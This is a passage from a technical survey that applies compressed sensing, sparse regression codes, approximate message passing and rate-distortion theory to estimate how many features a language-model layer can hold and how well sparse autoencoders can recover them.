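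Researchers disagree about how much weight to give the failure of polynomials. Many papers relied on a conjecture that, for symmetric problems with some noise, this failure implies that every fast algorithm fails. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025) refuted one version, and *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) refuted the standard polynomial-time version. The theorems about polynomials still hold, but they don't rule out other fast methods. *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (2026), which appeared between the two refutations, still calls the approach a valuable tool for predicting hardness. The counterexamples were constructed for the purpose, and nobody has found one for sparse recovery with ordinary noise. But when the noise is exponentially small, methods based on lattices (regular grids of points) can recover on/off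 features from a single measurement in polynomial time.

A third line of evidence concerns less well-behaved dictionaries. *Sparse Linear Regression and Lattice Problems* (2024) proves that sparse regression is hard for some of them if certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case. For each of these dictionaries, the lattice problem is related to how close the columns are to being linearly dependent. For well-spread Gaussian dictionaries, the proof covers only widths at which many sparse vectors fit h, so it doesn't explain the gap for those dictionaries. *Sparse Linear Regression is Easy on Random Supports* (2025) makes no assumption about the dictionary but draws the support at random, and gives an efficient algorithm with low prediction error. Low prediction error means that Wx′ is close to the true Wx, but x′ can still have the wrong features.

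The gap is a well-supported conjecture for random dictionaries with some noise. If an SAE misses features at a width inside the gap, the activation vector may still contain the information needed to recover them.

### Compressed sensing in interpretability research

Elhage and colleagues used the k log(n/k) formula in their toy-model paper to estimate how many features a layer can hold. If each feature is active with probability p, then k = pn and the width must be at least of order np log(1/p). For a fixed p, the number of features can grow at most in proportion to the width. This bound applies to any decoder that tolerates small disturbances, so a layer read by a weaker decoder may hold fewer features.

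In *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) make compressed sensing the middle step of a three-step argument: training produces representations that depend linearly on the underlying features, sparse coding separates the features, and behavioural tests check whether people can interpret the result. For the linear step, they cite a theorem about networks trained to classify. In their 2025 preprint, *From superposition to sparse codes*, they acknowledge that the theorem assumes as many dimensions as features, so it doesn't cover superposition. They also test linearity more directly there, using an image model. The sum of the activation vectors for an elephant and for a pink ball is close to the vector for a picture of both, and ten further examples gave similar results.

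The preprint includes a chart of when compressed sensing predicts recovery at the widths of several models, one of them a LLaMA model with 4,096 dimensions. The boundary is d = k log(n/k), with constant factors left out. Those factors matter a great deal when reading the chart for a large SAE. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the largest number of active features is:

| Rule | Active features |
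|---|---|
| Chart's formula, constant set to one | 545 |
| L1 minimisation, no noise, typical supports | about 370 |
| L1 minimisation, no noise, every support | about 150 |
| Lasso, faint noise, typical supports | about 143 |
| One threshold layer, on/off features, typical supports | about 62 |

An SAE with 200 active features per input would be far inside the chart's recoverable region but outside the lasso's. The last row is the closest comparison for a basic SAE, though the SAE's learned probes may do better.

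Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, found the same formula by training Elhage and colleagues' toy model with equally important features. Their main runs used 10,000 features, with 50 active on average. In narrow layers, the features split into two groups, one with directions of substantial length and one with directions of nearly zero length, even though all the features were statistically identical. As the width grew, more features joined the first group, until the network represented all of them at a critical width of order k log(n/k).

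Leaving a feature out adds a fixed squared error, about the mean square of its value. Representing it adds error from interference, which grows roughly as k² log(n/k) and falls as 1/d. The two errors are comparable when d is of order k log(n/k), which explains the match with the classical compressed sensing formula. The match isn't evidence that networks do compressed sensing, because the toy model reads features with one ReLU layer and doesn't run L1 minimisation. Guo and colleagues instead connect it to the width at which a single thresholding step stops working.

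The result does set a limit that no decoder can overcome, because h contains no information about a feature if training has given it a direction of length zero. When features differ in frequency, the network tends to leave out the rare ones, and the critical width rises.

### Do the assumptions hold for a language model?

All of these recovery theorems assume that the decoder has the dictionary. Klindt and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic for neural networks and turn to sparse coding, which alternates between estimating the feature values and updating the dictionary.

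The dictionary also has to be incoherent enough. The constant δ in the restricted isometry property is at least as large as the coherence, so a single pair of features with an overlap of 0.9 makes δ at least 0.9, and the usual guarantee of recovery for every input no longer applies. On typical inputs, a decoder may confuse those two features but still recover unrelated ones correctly. Telling the pair apart as reliably as two orthogonal features requires noise energy ten times lower. The Donoho–Tanner thresholds don't apply to such a dictionary, because they assume random columns.

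The number of active features, k, is unknown too. L1 minimisation doesn't need k, but without it we can't tell which side of a threshold a layer is on. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, tried to measure it with sparse coding. On synthetic data, counting the nonzero coefficients gave too high a number. Dividing the sum of the coefficients by the largest one worked better, but this measure levelled off above about 20 active features. It may also become unreliable when there are far more features than dimensions, which is when we would most like to know k, because sums of features then start to look Gaussian. In the small language models they tested, activations at every layer examined were sparser by these measures than Gaussian data, which supports the sparse model but doesn't determine k.

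Finally, inputs may not be exactly sparse. Suppose that besides 20 features of value 1, another 1,000 are active at 0.01. Together, these faint features have 0.5% of the squared length of the main ones. A decoder set to recover 20 features can treat them as noise with almost no loss of accuracy. But at 4,096 dimensions, this much noise hides values below about 0.03, including the faint features. Recovering all 1,020 by L1 minimisation would take about 9,500 dimensions, assuming no other noise. Deng and colleagues' sparse reconstructions for language models also left part of the activations unexplained. That remainder could be faint features, features missing from the dictionary, or something that isn't a sum of directions, and each would require a different correction to k or to the noise level.

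## Sparse regression codes and channel capacity

When all active features have the same strength, an exhaustive search can find them at widths where no known fast decoder can. Sparse regression codes (SPARCs) avoid this problem because their designers can choose the strengths and the layout of the dictionary. SPARC theory also shows how many sums of random columns a receiver can tell apart at a given noise level.

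### Building a codeword

A sparse regression code uses a matrix with d rows and n columns, whose entries are independent Gaussian numbers of variance 1/d, so every column has length close to 1. The columns are divided into k sections of B = n/k columns each. The sender encodes a message entirely in the choice of one column from each section. It multiplies the column chosen from section ℓ by a value c_ℓ that sender and receiver agreed on beforehand, then sends the sum of the results.

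There are Bᵏ possible codewords, so each one carries k ln B nats, or k log₂ B bits (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If B is a power of two, encoding is simple. The sender splits the message into k strings of log₂ B bits and uses each string as the number of a column in its section.

With a million columns and k = 20, there are 20 sections of 50,000 columns, and a codeword carries 312 bits. Without sections, any 20 of the million columns could be active, which gives 338 bits. Using sections shortens the message by only 8%, and the decoder can use the fact that each section has exactly one active column.

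The channel adds independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² to each of the d coordinates. The signal-to-noise ratio, snr, is then (c₁² + … + c_k²)/(dσ²). The rate is R = k ln B/d nats per dimension, and the capacity of this channel is

C = ½ ln(1 + snr).

### The capacity theorem

Shannon's random codes use a separate random vector for every message. For 312 bits, that would take about 10⁹⁴ vectors. A SPARC makes the same number of codewords from a million columns, but many of its codewords share columns and so resemble one another. Barron and Joseph proved that this resemblance does not lower the achievable rate. With equal coefficients, SPARCs are reliable at every rate below C if the decoder uses least squares, meaning that it picks the permitted sum closest to the received vector. The probability that more than a fraction ε of the sections come out wrong is at most about

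exp(−γd · min(Δ², ε)),

where Δ = C − R and γ is a positive constant that depends on the snr.

The proof compares the true codeword with codewords that differ from it in some fraction of the sections. Suppose a codeword differs in half of them. Those sections carry half the message and half the power. At an snr of 15, the capacity is 2 bits per dimension, so half the message needs at most 1 bit per dimension. Half the power supports ½ log₂(1 + 7.5) = 1.54 bits per dimension, which is enough for the decoder to distinguish the true codeword from the others. The same comparison works for every fraction, because reducing the power always reduces the capacity by a smaller proportion.

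The margin is smallest for rivals with only a few wrong sections, and there are many ways to choose those sections. Larger sections help because they come with more dimensions per section. The theorem therefore requires B to be at least kᵃ, where a depends on the snr. Near capacity and for many sections, a is about 3.1 at an snr of 15 and about 37 at an snr of 1. In the example, B = 50,000 and k = 20, so B is about k³·⁶, which is enough at an snr of 15 but far too small at an snr of 1. A code that violates the condition may still work, because the theorem shows only that the condition is sufficient.

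To remove the last few errors, Barron and Joseph add an outer Reed–Solomon code, which permits only some of the possible choices of columns. Any two permitted choices then differ in many sections, so the decoder can correct a small fraction of sections decoded wrongly.

Dividing 312 bits by the capacity gives 624 dimensions at an snr of 1 and 156 at an snr of 15. These figures apply to long codes. For short codes, Barron and Joseph use Polyanskiy, Poor and Verdú's approximation of the best rate any code can reach at a given length and error probability. At an error probability of 1%, the approximation gives about 726 dimensions at an snr of 1 and 170 at an snr of 15.

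### Adaptive successive decoding

A search through 2³¹² codewords is impossible. Joseph and Barron (2012), in *Fast Sparse Superposition Codes have Exponentially Small Error Probability*, gave the first practical decoder with a proof that it can approach capacity:

1. Scale the received vector to length √d and take its inner product with every column.
2. Accept each column whose inner product exceeds √(2 ln B) by a small margin.
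3. Subtract the accepted columns, multiplied by their coefficients, from the received vector.
4. Repeat with what remains until no further column passes.

After scaling, the inner products of wrong columns are approximately standard Gaussian, so this threshold rejects nearly all of them. Each subtraction removes interference, which makes weaker columns easier to detect in the next round.

In each round, the decoder considers every remaining section and decodes those with the clearest readings first. If it worked through the sections in a fixed order, a mistake in an early section would disturb all the later ones, and with many sections the mistakes would accumulate.

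### Approximate message passing

If the decoder in this scheme picks a wrong column, it subtracts something that was never in the signal, and the error persists. Approximate message passing (AMP) avoids choosing columns early by keeping a graded estimate of every coefficient.

Let h = Wx + noise be the received vector, and let S = c₁² + … + c_k². Starting from the estimate x₀ = 0, Venkataramanan and colleagues give the steps as follows:

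- rₜ = h − Wxₜ + bₜrₜ₋₁, with bₜ = (S − |xₜ|²)/(dτ²ₜ₋₁)
- sₜ = xₜ + Wᵀrₜ
- for column i in section ℓ, the new estimate is c_ℓ · exp(c_ℓsᵢ/τₜ²) / Σⱼ exp(c_ℓsⱼ/τₜ²), where the sum covers the columns j of that section.

The first line computes what the current estimate leaves unexplained and adds a correction, which is zero in the first round. The second line produces a noisy reading of every coefficient, with noise of variance τₜ². The third line turns the readings in each section into probabilities that sum to 1 and multiplies them by c_ℓ. The result is the estimate with the lowest mean squared error if the noise in the readings is Gaussian.

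In the first round, sₜ is Wᵀh, so one round of AMP is a linear readout followed by a nonlinearity, much like an SAE encoder. Later rounds reduce the interference left by the first.

The correction bₜrₜ₋₁ is called the Onsager term, after a similar term in physics. It is needed because the decoder uses the same matrix W in every round. The error in xₜ therefore depends on W, and multiplying by W again can reinforce old errors. If the error were independent of W, the interference in each reading would look like fresh Gaussian noise. For large random matrices, the Onsager term cancels the dependence, so the interference does look like fresh Gaussian noise.

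The readings then have a simple description, known as state evolution. The noise in them comes from the channel and from the coefficients that the decoder has not yet estimated correctly:

τ²ₜ₊₁ = σ² + (expected squared error of xₜ₊₁)/d, starting from τ₀² = σ² + S/d.

The expected error depends only on τₜ, so τₜ is enough to predict the decoder's progress. Venkataramanan and colleagues compared this prediction with 200 runs using 1,024 sections of 512 columns each. The average error was almost indistinguishable from the prediction at every step.

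The proven guarantee for AMP is much weaker than its performance in these simulations. The error bound contains the factor (T!)^17, where T is the number of rounds, so it is informative only for enormous codes.

### Why equal coefficients stall fast decoders

State evolution has an especially simple form when the sections are very large. The decoder can identify the column in section ℓ in the next round if

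c_ℓ² > 2τₜ² ln B,

and learns almost nothing about it otherwise. In other words, the active coefficient must exceed the largest of B noise readings.

If all coefficients are equal, every section faces the same test. In the first round, τ² is σ² + S/d, and the condition becomes

R < ½ · snr/(1 + snr).

All sections pass at once below this rate, and none pass above it. When none pass, the estimate doesn't improve, so τ² doesn't change and every later round fails too. The limit is always below half a nat, or 0.72 bits per dimension, no matter how low the noise is. Joseph and Barron found the same threshold for their decoder. Barron and Joseph also found it in a preliminary analysis of a convex method related to L1 minimisation, so the limit isn't specific to decoders that work in rounds.

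| Dimensions needed for 312 bits | snr = 1 | snr = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 624 | 156 |
| Best short code, 1% failure | 726 | 170 |
| Fast decoding, equal coefficients, limit for large sections | 866 | 462 |

The last row overestimates the dimensions needed for sections of realistic size, because convergence to the sharp test is very slow as B grows. For 50,000 columns per section at an snr of 15, the recursion gives a threshold of roughly 250 dimensions, not 462, though even this estimate is rough with only 20 sections. Simulations by Venkataramanan and colleagues are consistent with this. With 512 columns per section, equal coefficients gave the lowest error for rates up to 1 bit per dimension, well above the theoretical limit of 0.72.

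### Unequal coefficients

Decoding stalls because no section can pass the test in the first round. A designer can fix this by making some coefficients larger than others, which coding theorists call power allocation. The strong sections then pass first, and subtracting them lowers τ², which lets the next strongest pass, and so on.

The right schedule follows from assuming that the sections are decoded one at a time, with all later sections acting as noise. For each section to carry an equal share of the capacity, its power c_ℓ² must be proportional to e^(−2Cℓ/k). With 20 sections, the strongest coefficient is then only 3.7 times the weakest at an snr of 15, and 1.4 times the weakest at an snr of 1.

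For very large codes with this schedule, each round of AMP decodes a further fraction ln(C/R)/(2C) of the sections. At an snr of 15 and a rate of 80% of capacity, that fraction is 8%, so the decoder finishes in 13 rounds. The number of rounds grows without limit as the rate approaches capacity.

Joseph and Barron proved that their decoder reaches every rate below capacity with this schedule, but the guaranteed rate approaches capacity slowly as B, the number of columns per section, grows. The guaranteed rate is lower than capacity by a factor of about 1 + 1/√(π ln B), which is still a loss of about 15% when B is 50,000.

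The exponential schedule also performs poorly at practical sizes, because it gives the first sections too much power and the last too little. Venkataramanan and colleagues therefore give each block of sections just enough power to pass its test, until the remaining power, divided equally, is enough for the remaining sections. In their simulations, flattening the end of the schedule cut the error rate by a few orders of magnitude at rates well below capacity.

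### Spatial coupling

Fast decoders can also approach capacity with equal coefficients if the matrix has a suitable layout, called spatial coupling. This layout divides the sections into groups and the dimensions into blocks, both arranged in a line, and each group contributes only to a few neighbouring blocks.

The blocks at the two ends receive contributions from fewer groups, so the sections there face less interference and decode first. Once the decoder has subtracted them, their neighbours also face less interference, so decoding spreads from both ends towards the middle. This requires a few extra blocks of dimensions at the ends, which matter less as the line gets longer.

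Venkataramanan and colleagues simulated a code with 32 groups, each spread over six blocks. It had 2,048 sections of 512 columns each in 12,284 dimensions, and a rate of 1.5 bits per dimension at an snr of 15. The theoretical limit for equal coefficients without coupling is 0.68 bits per dimension at this snr.

Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Capacity-achieving sparse superposition codes with spatially coupled VAMP decoder*, extended this result beyond matrices with independent entries. Vector AMP (VAMP) is a variant for matrices whose columns have been randomly rotated but whose singular values may follow any chosen distribution. The singular values enter through the function

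F(u) = average of λ/(λu + σ²),

where λ runs over the squared nonzero singular values, scaled to average 1. Without coupling, decoding succeeds up to the rate F(1)/2. With coupling, it succeeds up to half the area under F between 0 and 1, which is larger because F decreases.

If all the nonzero singular values are equal, F(u) is 1/(u + σ²). The first limit is then the familiar ½ · snr/(1 + snr), and the second is the capacity. Any other distribution gives less. A matrix with equal nonzero singular values is a tight frame, so the same property minimises average interference for a linear probe and lets this decoder reach capacity.

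Liu and colleagues' proof analyses state evolution as the number of sections goes to infinity, and then as the section size does. Bounds for finite codes remain an open problem. Liu and colleagues also tested a code with 16,384 sections of only 16 columns each, at 1.6 bits per dimension and a signal-to-noise ratio of 15. The coupled decoder got fewer than one section in a thousand wrong, while the uncoupled version with equal coefficients failed.

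### From messages to features

If the message is the set of active features, capacity gives the critical width of the all-or-nothing result again. Reliable recovery requires, approximately,

k log(n/k) ≤ (d/2) log(1 + snr).

A layer with 4,096 dimensions and an snr of 1 can carry 2,048 bits. This is enough to identify about 144 active features out of a million. At an snr of 15, the limit is about 685.

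The left-hand side counts supports as if all were equally likely. If features are correlated, the entropy of the support, which is the average number of bits needed to specify it, replaces this count. The channel limits how much information h can contain about the support, and a decoder that is almost always right needs nearly as many bits of that information as the entropy. In the earlier example with 10,000 families of features, the entropy is 114 bits instead of 338, so at an snr of 15 the lower bound on the width falls from 169 to 57 dimensions.

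Entropy gives a lower bound on width, but a layer of that width may still be too narrow. Suppose that half of all inputs activate no features and the other half activate a random set of 20. The entropy is about 170 bits, but each input with active features needs 338. Coding theory avoids this problem by encoding many messages together, so that messages that need few bits leave room for those that need more. A layer cannot do this because it has to represent each input separately in d dimensions.

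Correlations between features can also serve as the outer code. If some combinations of features never occur, a decoder can use that fact to correct mistakes, as the Reed–Solomon code does for sections. But the decoder needs information about which combinations never occur, and an ordinary SAE encoder can make only limited use of it because it computes each feature separately.

### What the noise is

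All of these limits depend on the snr, and a trained network usually has no random noise. The same input always gives the same activation vector. One candidate for the noise is rounding, since computers store activations with finite precision. Shi and colleagues give the corresponding counting bound. If each coordinate lies between −A and A and the smallest distinguishable difference is δ, then distinguishing N messages requires

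log₂ N ≤ d log₂(1 + 2A/δ).

With 256 levels per coordinate, each dimension carries at most 8 bits, so identifying 20 active features out of a million takes at least 43 dimensions. A layer with 4,096 dimensions could in principle carry enough bits to identify about 3,400 active features. Rounding is therefore unlikely to limit recovery in practice.

If precision is unlimited, a layer's width does not limit how many features it can represent. Two dimensions were enough in the earlier noiseless example, and one is enough for on/off features if their directions are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The binary digits of the activation then show which features are active, but the slightest disturbance would destroy most of this information. Any claim about how many features fit into a layer of a given width therefore depends on an assumed level of noise or precision, even if that level is not stated.

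A more relevant candidate is structure that the dictionary leaves out. Shi and colleagues write h = Wx + ξ, where ξ can stand for noise or for unmodelled structure. If an SAE leaves 10% of the squared length of h unexplained, and this remainder is unrelated to the features, the snr is 9 and the formula gives 1.66 bits per dimension. This figure describes what a decoder can do if it treats the remainder as random. It is not a hard limit on the layer, because Gaussian noise is the most harmful kind for a given power and unexplained structure is rarely Gaussian. Some of the remainder may also be features that a better dictionary would include, and these would then count as signal.

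A third candidate is dropout, which sets randomly chosen neurons to zero during training and so acts as a real noisy channel. Engineers switch it off afterwards, but the network may keep the redundancy it developed to cope with the noise. This explanation applies only to networks trained with dropout or some other random disturbance.

### An earlier coding account of polysemantic neurons

Dropout was central to one of the first attempts to apply coding theory to this problem. In *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, Marshall and Kirchner (2024) argued that neurons respond to several features because efficient codes use each neuron for many purposes. If each layer loses a fraction D of its neurons, a code without redundancy keeps only (1 − D)ᴺ of its information after N layers, while a code with error correction can keep 1 − D. With ten layers and 20% dropout,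 these fractions are about 11% and 80%.

They also calculated how many dimensions an optimal code needs per feature. If a feature is nonzero with probability p and its value then takes H bits to describe, the answer is

p + (1/H) × (−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)).

For values of 16 or 32 bits, they shortened this to p and found that it fits the toy-model results of Elhage and colleagues well. The shortened formula gives one dimension per active feature, which is too few when features are very rare. In the example with a million features, it gives 20 dimensions, while the full formula with H = 16 gives 41. More than half of those 41 dimensions are needed to specify which features are active, which is the requirement that SPARC theory measures.

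Their main empirical tool was the covariance of the activations. They took a steep fall in its eigenvalues as a sign of redundancy and found that more dropout generally made the fall steeper. But a slow fall is weaker evidence of an efficient code than this interpretation suggests, because a SPARC with random columns has almost equal eigenvalues at any rate, including rates so low that most of its capacity goes unused. Eigenvalues measure how evenly the activations fill the space, and a highly redundant code can fill it evenly.

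Marshall and Kirchner also warned that a nearly optimal code may be very hard to interpret, because for some tasks no polynomial-time method can decode the optimal code in almost all cases. SPARCs show that an efficient code can sometimes be decoded quickly, although they are designed to make this possible.

### How far the analogy holds

The best argument for the comparison is that both problems have the same equation. The theory also doesn't depend on Gaussian entries. Least squares reaches capacity with random entries of ±1, and in simulations by Venkataramanan and colleagues, AMP made no more errors with rows of Hadamard matrices, which are highly structured, than with Gaussian entries.

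The lack of sections is a smaller obstacle than it may seem, because sections lower the code's rate by only a few per cent and exist mainly to simplify the decoder and its analysis. Some features of a language model do form natural sections. For example, features for token identity are mutually exclusive, because exactly one entry of the vocabulary is the current token. Most features don't form such groups, so a decoder for them cannot assume that exactly one feature per group is active.

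A more serious difference is that a SPARC fixes its coefficients in advance, whereas a feature's strength varies and often carries information, which uses up some of the capacity. Feature strengths are usually unequal, which may help a fast decoder as power allocation does, but no one has tuned them so that each group of features becomes readable just as the previous group is subtracted. There is also no obvious reason for training to produce the chain of overlapping blocks that spatial coupling needs.

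Codes and networks are also optimized for different goals. A code designer wants to send as many bits as possible and counts every wrong section as an error. A network is trained to make accurate predictions, and a later layer may need only a few of the features in h. Errors in the other features need not affect the predictions, so the network may work well even if no decoder could recover the full support. A network may also leave most of its capacity unused because a simpler readout improves its predictions more than extra features would. Once the noise is specified, capacity sets an upper limit on the number of recoverable features, but it gives little reason to expect a trained layer to be near that limit.

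### Predictions for feature recovery

For features of similar strength, synthetic data can show where recovery fails. In a SPARC with a million columns in 4,096 dimensions and the snr held at 15, decoding with equal coefficients should be easy for fast methods up to about 230 sections and impossible for any method beyond about 800. AMP should fail somewhere in between, at a point that state evolution predicts. An experimenter could train an SAE on the same synthetic vectors and compare where it fails with where AMP does. If the SAE fails at far fewer sections, a fast decoder could still have recovered the information that the SAE missed.

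When features differ widely in strength, the loss should be gradual and start with the weakest, as with any decoder that uses a threshold. The theory also predicts that subtracting the strong features will lower the weakest detectable strength by a factor of √(1 + snr), because it reduces the noise level τ from its initial value to σ.

If h has 4,096 dimensions and contains 20 features of value 1, with an snr of 15 and sections of 50,000 columns, a single pass should detect further features down to a strength of about 0.34. Subtracting the 20 features should lower that limit to about 0.08. A researcher could check this in a real model by extending the earlier test: add a small, known amount of one feature's direction to h, subtract the SAE's reconstruction of the strong features, and see whether the weak feature becomes detectable in the remainder. If the improvement is smaller than predicted,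 either the reconstruction is inaccurate or the remainder interferes more than random noise would.

Average error rates may also not show how a decoder fails. Venkataramanan and colleagues compared AMP on two codes with 1,024 sections each, one with 64 columns per section and the other with 4,096. Both codes got about 1% of sections wrong on average. With the larger sections, most runs had very few errors, but a few had a great many because a poor start prevented the later rounds from succeeding. If recovery of features depends on a similar chain of steps, its errors should cluster in a few inputs. A researcher would have to check how errors are distributed across inputs to see this, since an SAE that misses 1% of features on every input has the same average error as one that fails completely on 1% of inputs.

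## Rate-distortion theory and reconstruction error in sparse autoencoders

Channel coding concerns how many bits a receiver can recover from a noisy vector. Compression is the reverse problem of describing a vector of real numbers with a limited number of bits so that the receiver can reconstruct it as accurately as possible. An SAE similarly produces a short description of the activation vector h, consisting of its active units and their values, and then rebuilds h from that description. Rate-distortion theory gives the smallest average error possible for a description of a given length. For an SAE, this minimum depends mostly on how the activations are distributed.

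### Shannon's rate-distortion function

Let ĥ be the receiver's copy of h. The mutual information I(h; ĥ) is the number of bits that ĥ provides about h. The rate-distortion function R(D) is the smallest value of I(h; ĥ)/d over all ways of producing ĥ from h with an average squared error of at most D per dimension. Shannon proved that no code that meets this error limit can use fewer than R(D) bits per dimension, and that codes for long enough blocks of data come arbitrarily close.

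If the coordinates of h are independent Gaussians with variance σ², the function is ½ log₂(σ²/D), as Venkataramanan, Joseph and Tatikonda (2012), in *Lossy Compression via Sparse Linear Regression*, state in nats. Solving for the error gives

D = σ² · 2^(−2R).

With no bits, the best reconstruction is the mean, and the error is σ². Each additional bit per dimension divides the error by four. Other distributions with the same variance as this "white" Gaussian source allow an equal or smaller error for the same number of bits.

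### An SAE-sized example

Suppose a layer has d = 4,096 dimensions and its SAE has n = 65,536 units, of which k = 64 are active on each input. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a release of SAEs for the Qwen language models, includes some with the same d and n and with k = 50 or 100.

There are about 2⁷²⁸ possible supports, so the support carries at most 728 bits, or 0.18 bits per dimension. For white Gaussian activations, the formula gives an unexplained variance of 78% at this rate. If the value of each active unit carries another 8 bits, the total is 1,240 bits, or 0.30 bits per dimension, and this falls to 66%.

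An SAE cannot quite reach the 66% figure, which allows for any code of that length. For one fixed set of 64 columns, the best combination explains only 1.6% of a white vector on average (64 of 4,096 dimensions). Large deviations from this average are so rare that even the best of the 2⁷²⁸ sets explains only about 27%. Any dictionary therefore leaves at least 73% unexplained, even if the values have unlimited precision. Choosing the values freely is equivalent to only about 3 bits per active unit here.

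Some SAEs have units that are only on or off. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that such binary codes change the rate-distortion trade-off. The change is small for white activations, where the lower limit on the error rises from 73% to 78%.

### Sparse regression codes as compressors

In compression with a SPARC, the encoder looks for a sum of k columns, one from each section and with coefficients agreed in advance, that lies close to h. It then sends only the column numbers. The task resembles the encoding step of an SAE, but any sum close to h is acceptable, because h need not have been generated from a particular set of columns.

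With an exhaustive search, these codes reach the Gaussian limit. Venkataramanan, Joseph and Tatikonda proved this for rates above about 1.15 bits per dimension. *The Rate-Distortion Function and Excess-Distortion Exponent of Sparse Regression Codes* (Venkataramanan and Tatikonda, 2014) extended the result to the low rates at which SAEs operate. To get close to the limit at 0.18 bits per dimension, the second proof requires more than k³⁰⁰⁰ dictionary columns per section.

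A practical encoder comes from a companion paper by Venkataramanan, Sarkar and Tatikonda (2012), also titled *Lossy Compression via Sparse Linear Regression*. With B columns in each section, it works as follows:

1. Start with the residual r = h.
2. In the next section, find the column with the largest inner product with r.
3. Subtract that column, multiplied by the section's coefficient, from r.
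4. Repeat until every section has contributed one column.

The columns of a new section had no influence on r, just as inactive features have none on h, so their largest inner product with r/|r| is about √(2 ln B/d). If the coefficient is |r| times this number, the subtraction reduces the squared length of r by the fraction 2 ln B/d. After k sections, what remains is

|h|² (1 − 2 ln B/d)ᵏ ≈ |h|² e^(−2k ln B/d).

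The rate is (k ln B)/d nats per dimension, so this is the Gaussian limit. The length of r shrinks predictably enough that the designer can fix all the coefficients in advance, each slightly smaller than the last.

The encoder approaches the limit slowly, with a gap of order log log d/log d, because √(2 ln B) overestimates the largest of B Gaussian numbers. Reeves and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Lossy Compression via Sparse Regression Codes*, replaced this estimate with the true expected maximum ω. They proved that, with the best coefficients, the remaining fraction is very close to

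(d/(d + ω²))ᵏ.

With 64 sections of 1,024 columns in 4,096 dimensions, ω is about 3.25 and the formula gives a reconstruction error of 85%, compared with the Gaussian limit of 81% for the same 640 bits. Their bounds also show that the error varies little from one input to the next. In simulations with 16 columns per section, their coefficients gave a lower error than the 2012 schedule at every rate, with the largest advantage at high rates. At the SAE's size, the two schedules are nearly identical because ln B is much smaller than d.

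### Choosing columns one at a time or all at once

Reeves and Venkataramanan also cover codes that take several columns from each section. When 64 columns are chosen from a single section of 65,536, their encoder computes all the inner products with h once and keeps the 64 largest. A TopK SAE selects its features this way, though the dictionary here is random and untrained. The formula again gives an error of 85%. Using the inner products as coefficients, as a TopK SAE does, hardly changes this figure.

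The result holds for any vector independent of the dictionary, so it applies to real activations as well as white noise. A TopK SAE of this size with random columns should leave about 85% of the squared length of any activation vector as reconstruction error. Any improvement must come from fitting the dictionary or the encoder to the data.

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, built an SAE that chooses its units one at a time using matching pursuit, an older greedy method close to the SPARC encoder. At each step, it searches the whole dictionary for the column with the largest inner product with the residual, uses that inner product as the coefficient, and subtracts the scaled column from the residual.

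The two approaches differ most when columns overlap. Suppose h equals one column, and a second column has an inner product of 0.9 with it. TopK computes inner products of 1 and 0.9 and may keep both columns. Matching pursuit subtracts the first column, which leaves a residual of zero, so it does not select the second. As the companion paper *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) describes, each step of matching pursuit leaves a residual orthogonal to the column just chosen. The residual may still overlap with columns chosen earlier.

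Costa and colleagues compared the matching pursuit SAE with four one-pass designs on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. With ten active units, the one-pass SAEs stopped improving as their dictionaries grew, while the matching pursuit SAE kept improving. Its dictionary columns overlapped more overall, but the columns selected for any one image overlapped less. The first columns selected tended to look like whole digits, and later ones like pen strokes. The result fits the theoretical explanation for why subtraction helps, but MNIST is a small test, and language-model activations may behave differently.

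### What real activations add

Suppose an SAE of the example's size leaves 20% of the variance unexplained. If the activations were white noise, reaching that error would take about 4,755 bits, but the SAE uses 1,240. The difference of about 3,500 bits measures how far the activations are from white noise.

Results from Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with a width of 2,048, suggest that this structure is substantial. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the model with up to about 65,000 units, 80 or 160 of them active. If the activations were white, the bits in the support could reduce the error to no lower than 55% with 80 active units and 34% with 160. They found that doubling the number of active units had little effect on the variance explained, which they describe as "consistently substantial" across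 the network. This would be expected if the first 80 units already capture most of the variance that the dictionary can explain.

*Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026) provides another measurement, from a compressor trained on the activations of the language model GPT-2 Small. At one fairly early point in the network, compressing the activations from 12,288 bits per token to 150 left the model's predictions just as good. That is 0.2 bits per dimension, close to the rate of the SAE's support. White activations would have an error of 76% at that rate. Part of the compression may come from discarding variance that the model doesn't use. Deeper in the network, the compressor needed more bits to keep the predictions equally good.

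### Reverse water-filling

A better reference than white noise is a Gaussian source with the same covariance as the activations. Let λ₁, λ₂, … be the variances along the principal directions. The best code picks a level θ and treats each direction according to its variance:

- If λᵢ is below θ, it sends nothing, and the error in that direction is λᵢ.
- If λᵢ is above θ, it spends ½ log₂(λᵢ/θ) bits, which reduces the error to θ.

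Lowering θ uses more bits, and the designer stops when the budget runs out. This procedure is called reverse water-filling.

Suppose the variances fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on over 4,096 directions. The smallest possible error is then 27% of the total variance with 728 bits and 21% with 1,240 bits, compared with 78% and 66% for white activations. An SAE that uses 1,240 bits and has an error of 25% could therefore look impressive against the limit for white activations and still do worse than a code that ignores features.

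The covariance can also fail to capture the structure that SAEs are meant to find. Suppose each activation vector is the sum of 64 columns of a tight frame, each with coefficient 1 and all equally likely. The covariance is then white, and reverse water-filling gives an error of 78% at 728 bits, while a code with the right dictionary reconstructs the vector exactly with the same number of bits.

A researcher could test a real SAE by rounding its unit values to a fixed precision, counting the total bits, and comparing the resulting error with the water-filling value for the measured covariance at that bit count. If the SAE's error is lower, it has captured structure beyond the covariance, as the theory of sparse features predicts. A higher error would be ambiguous, because the features might exist even if the SAE describes them inefficiently.

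### The cost of one concept per unit

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, use a simpler measure of rate, the average number of active units. Distortion is still the mean squared error. They add a third quantity, polysemanticity, which measures how far each unit's direction is from the nearest true concept direction. It is zero when every unit represents a single concept.

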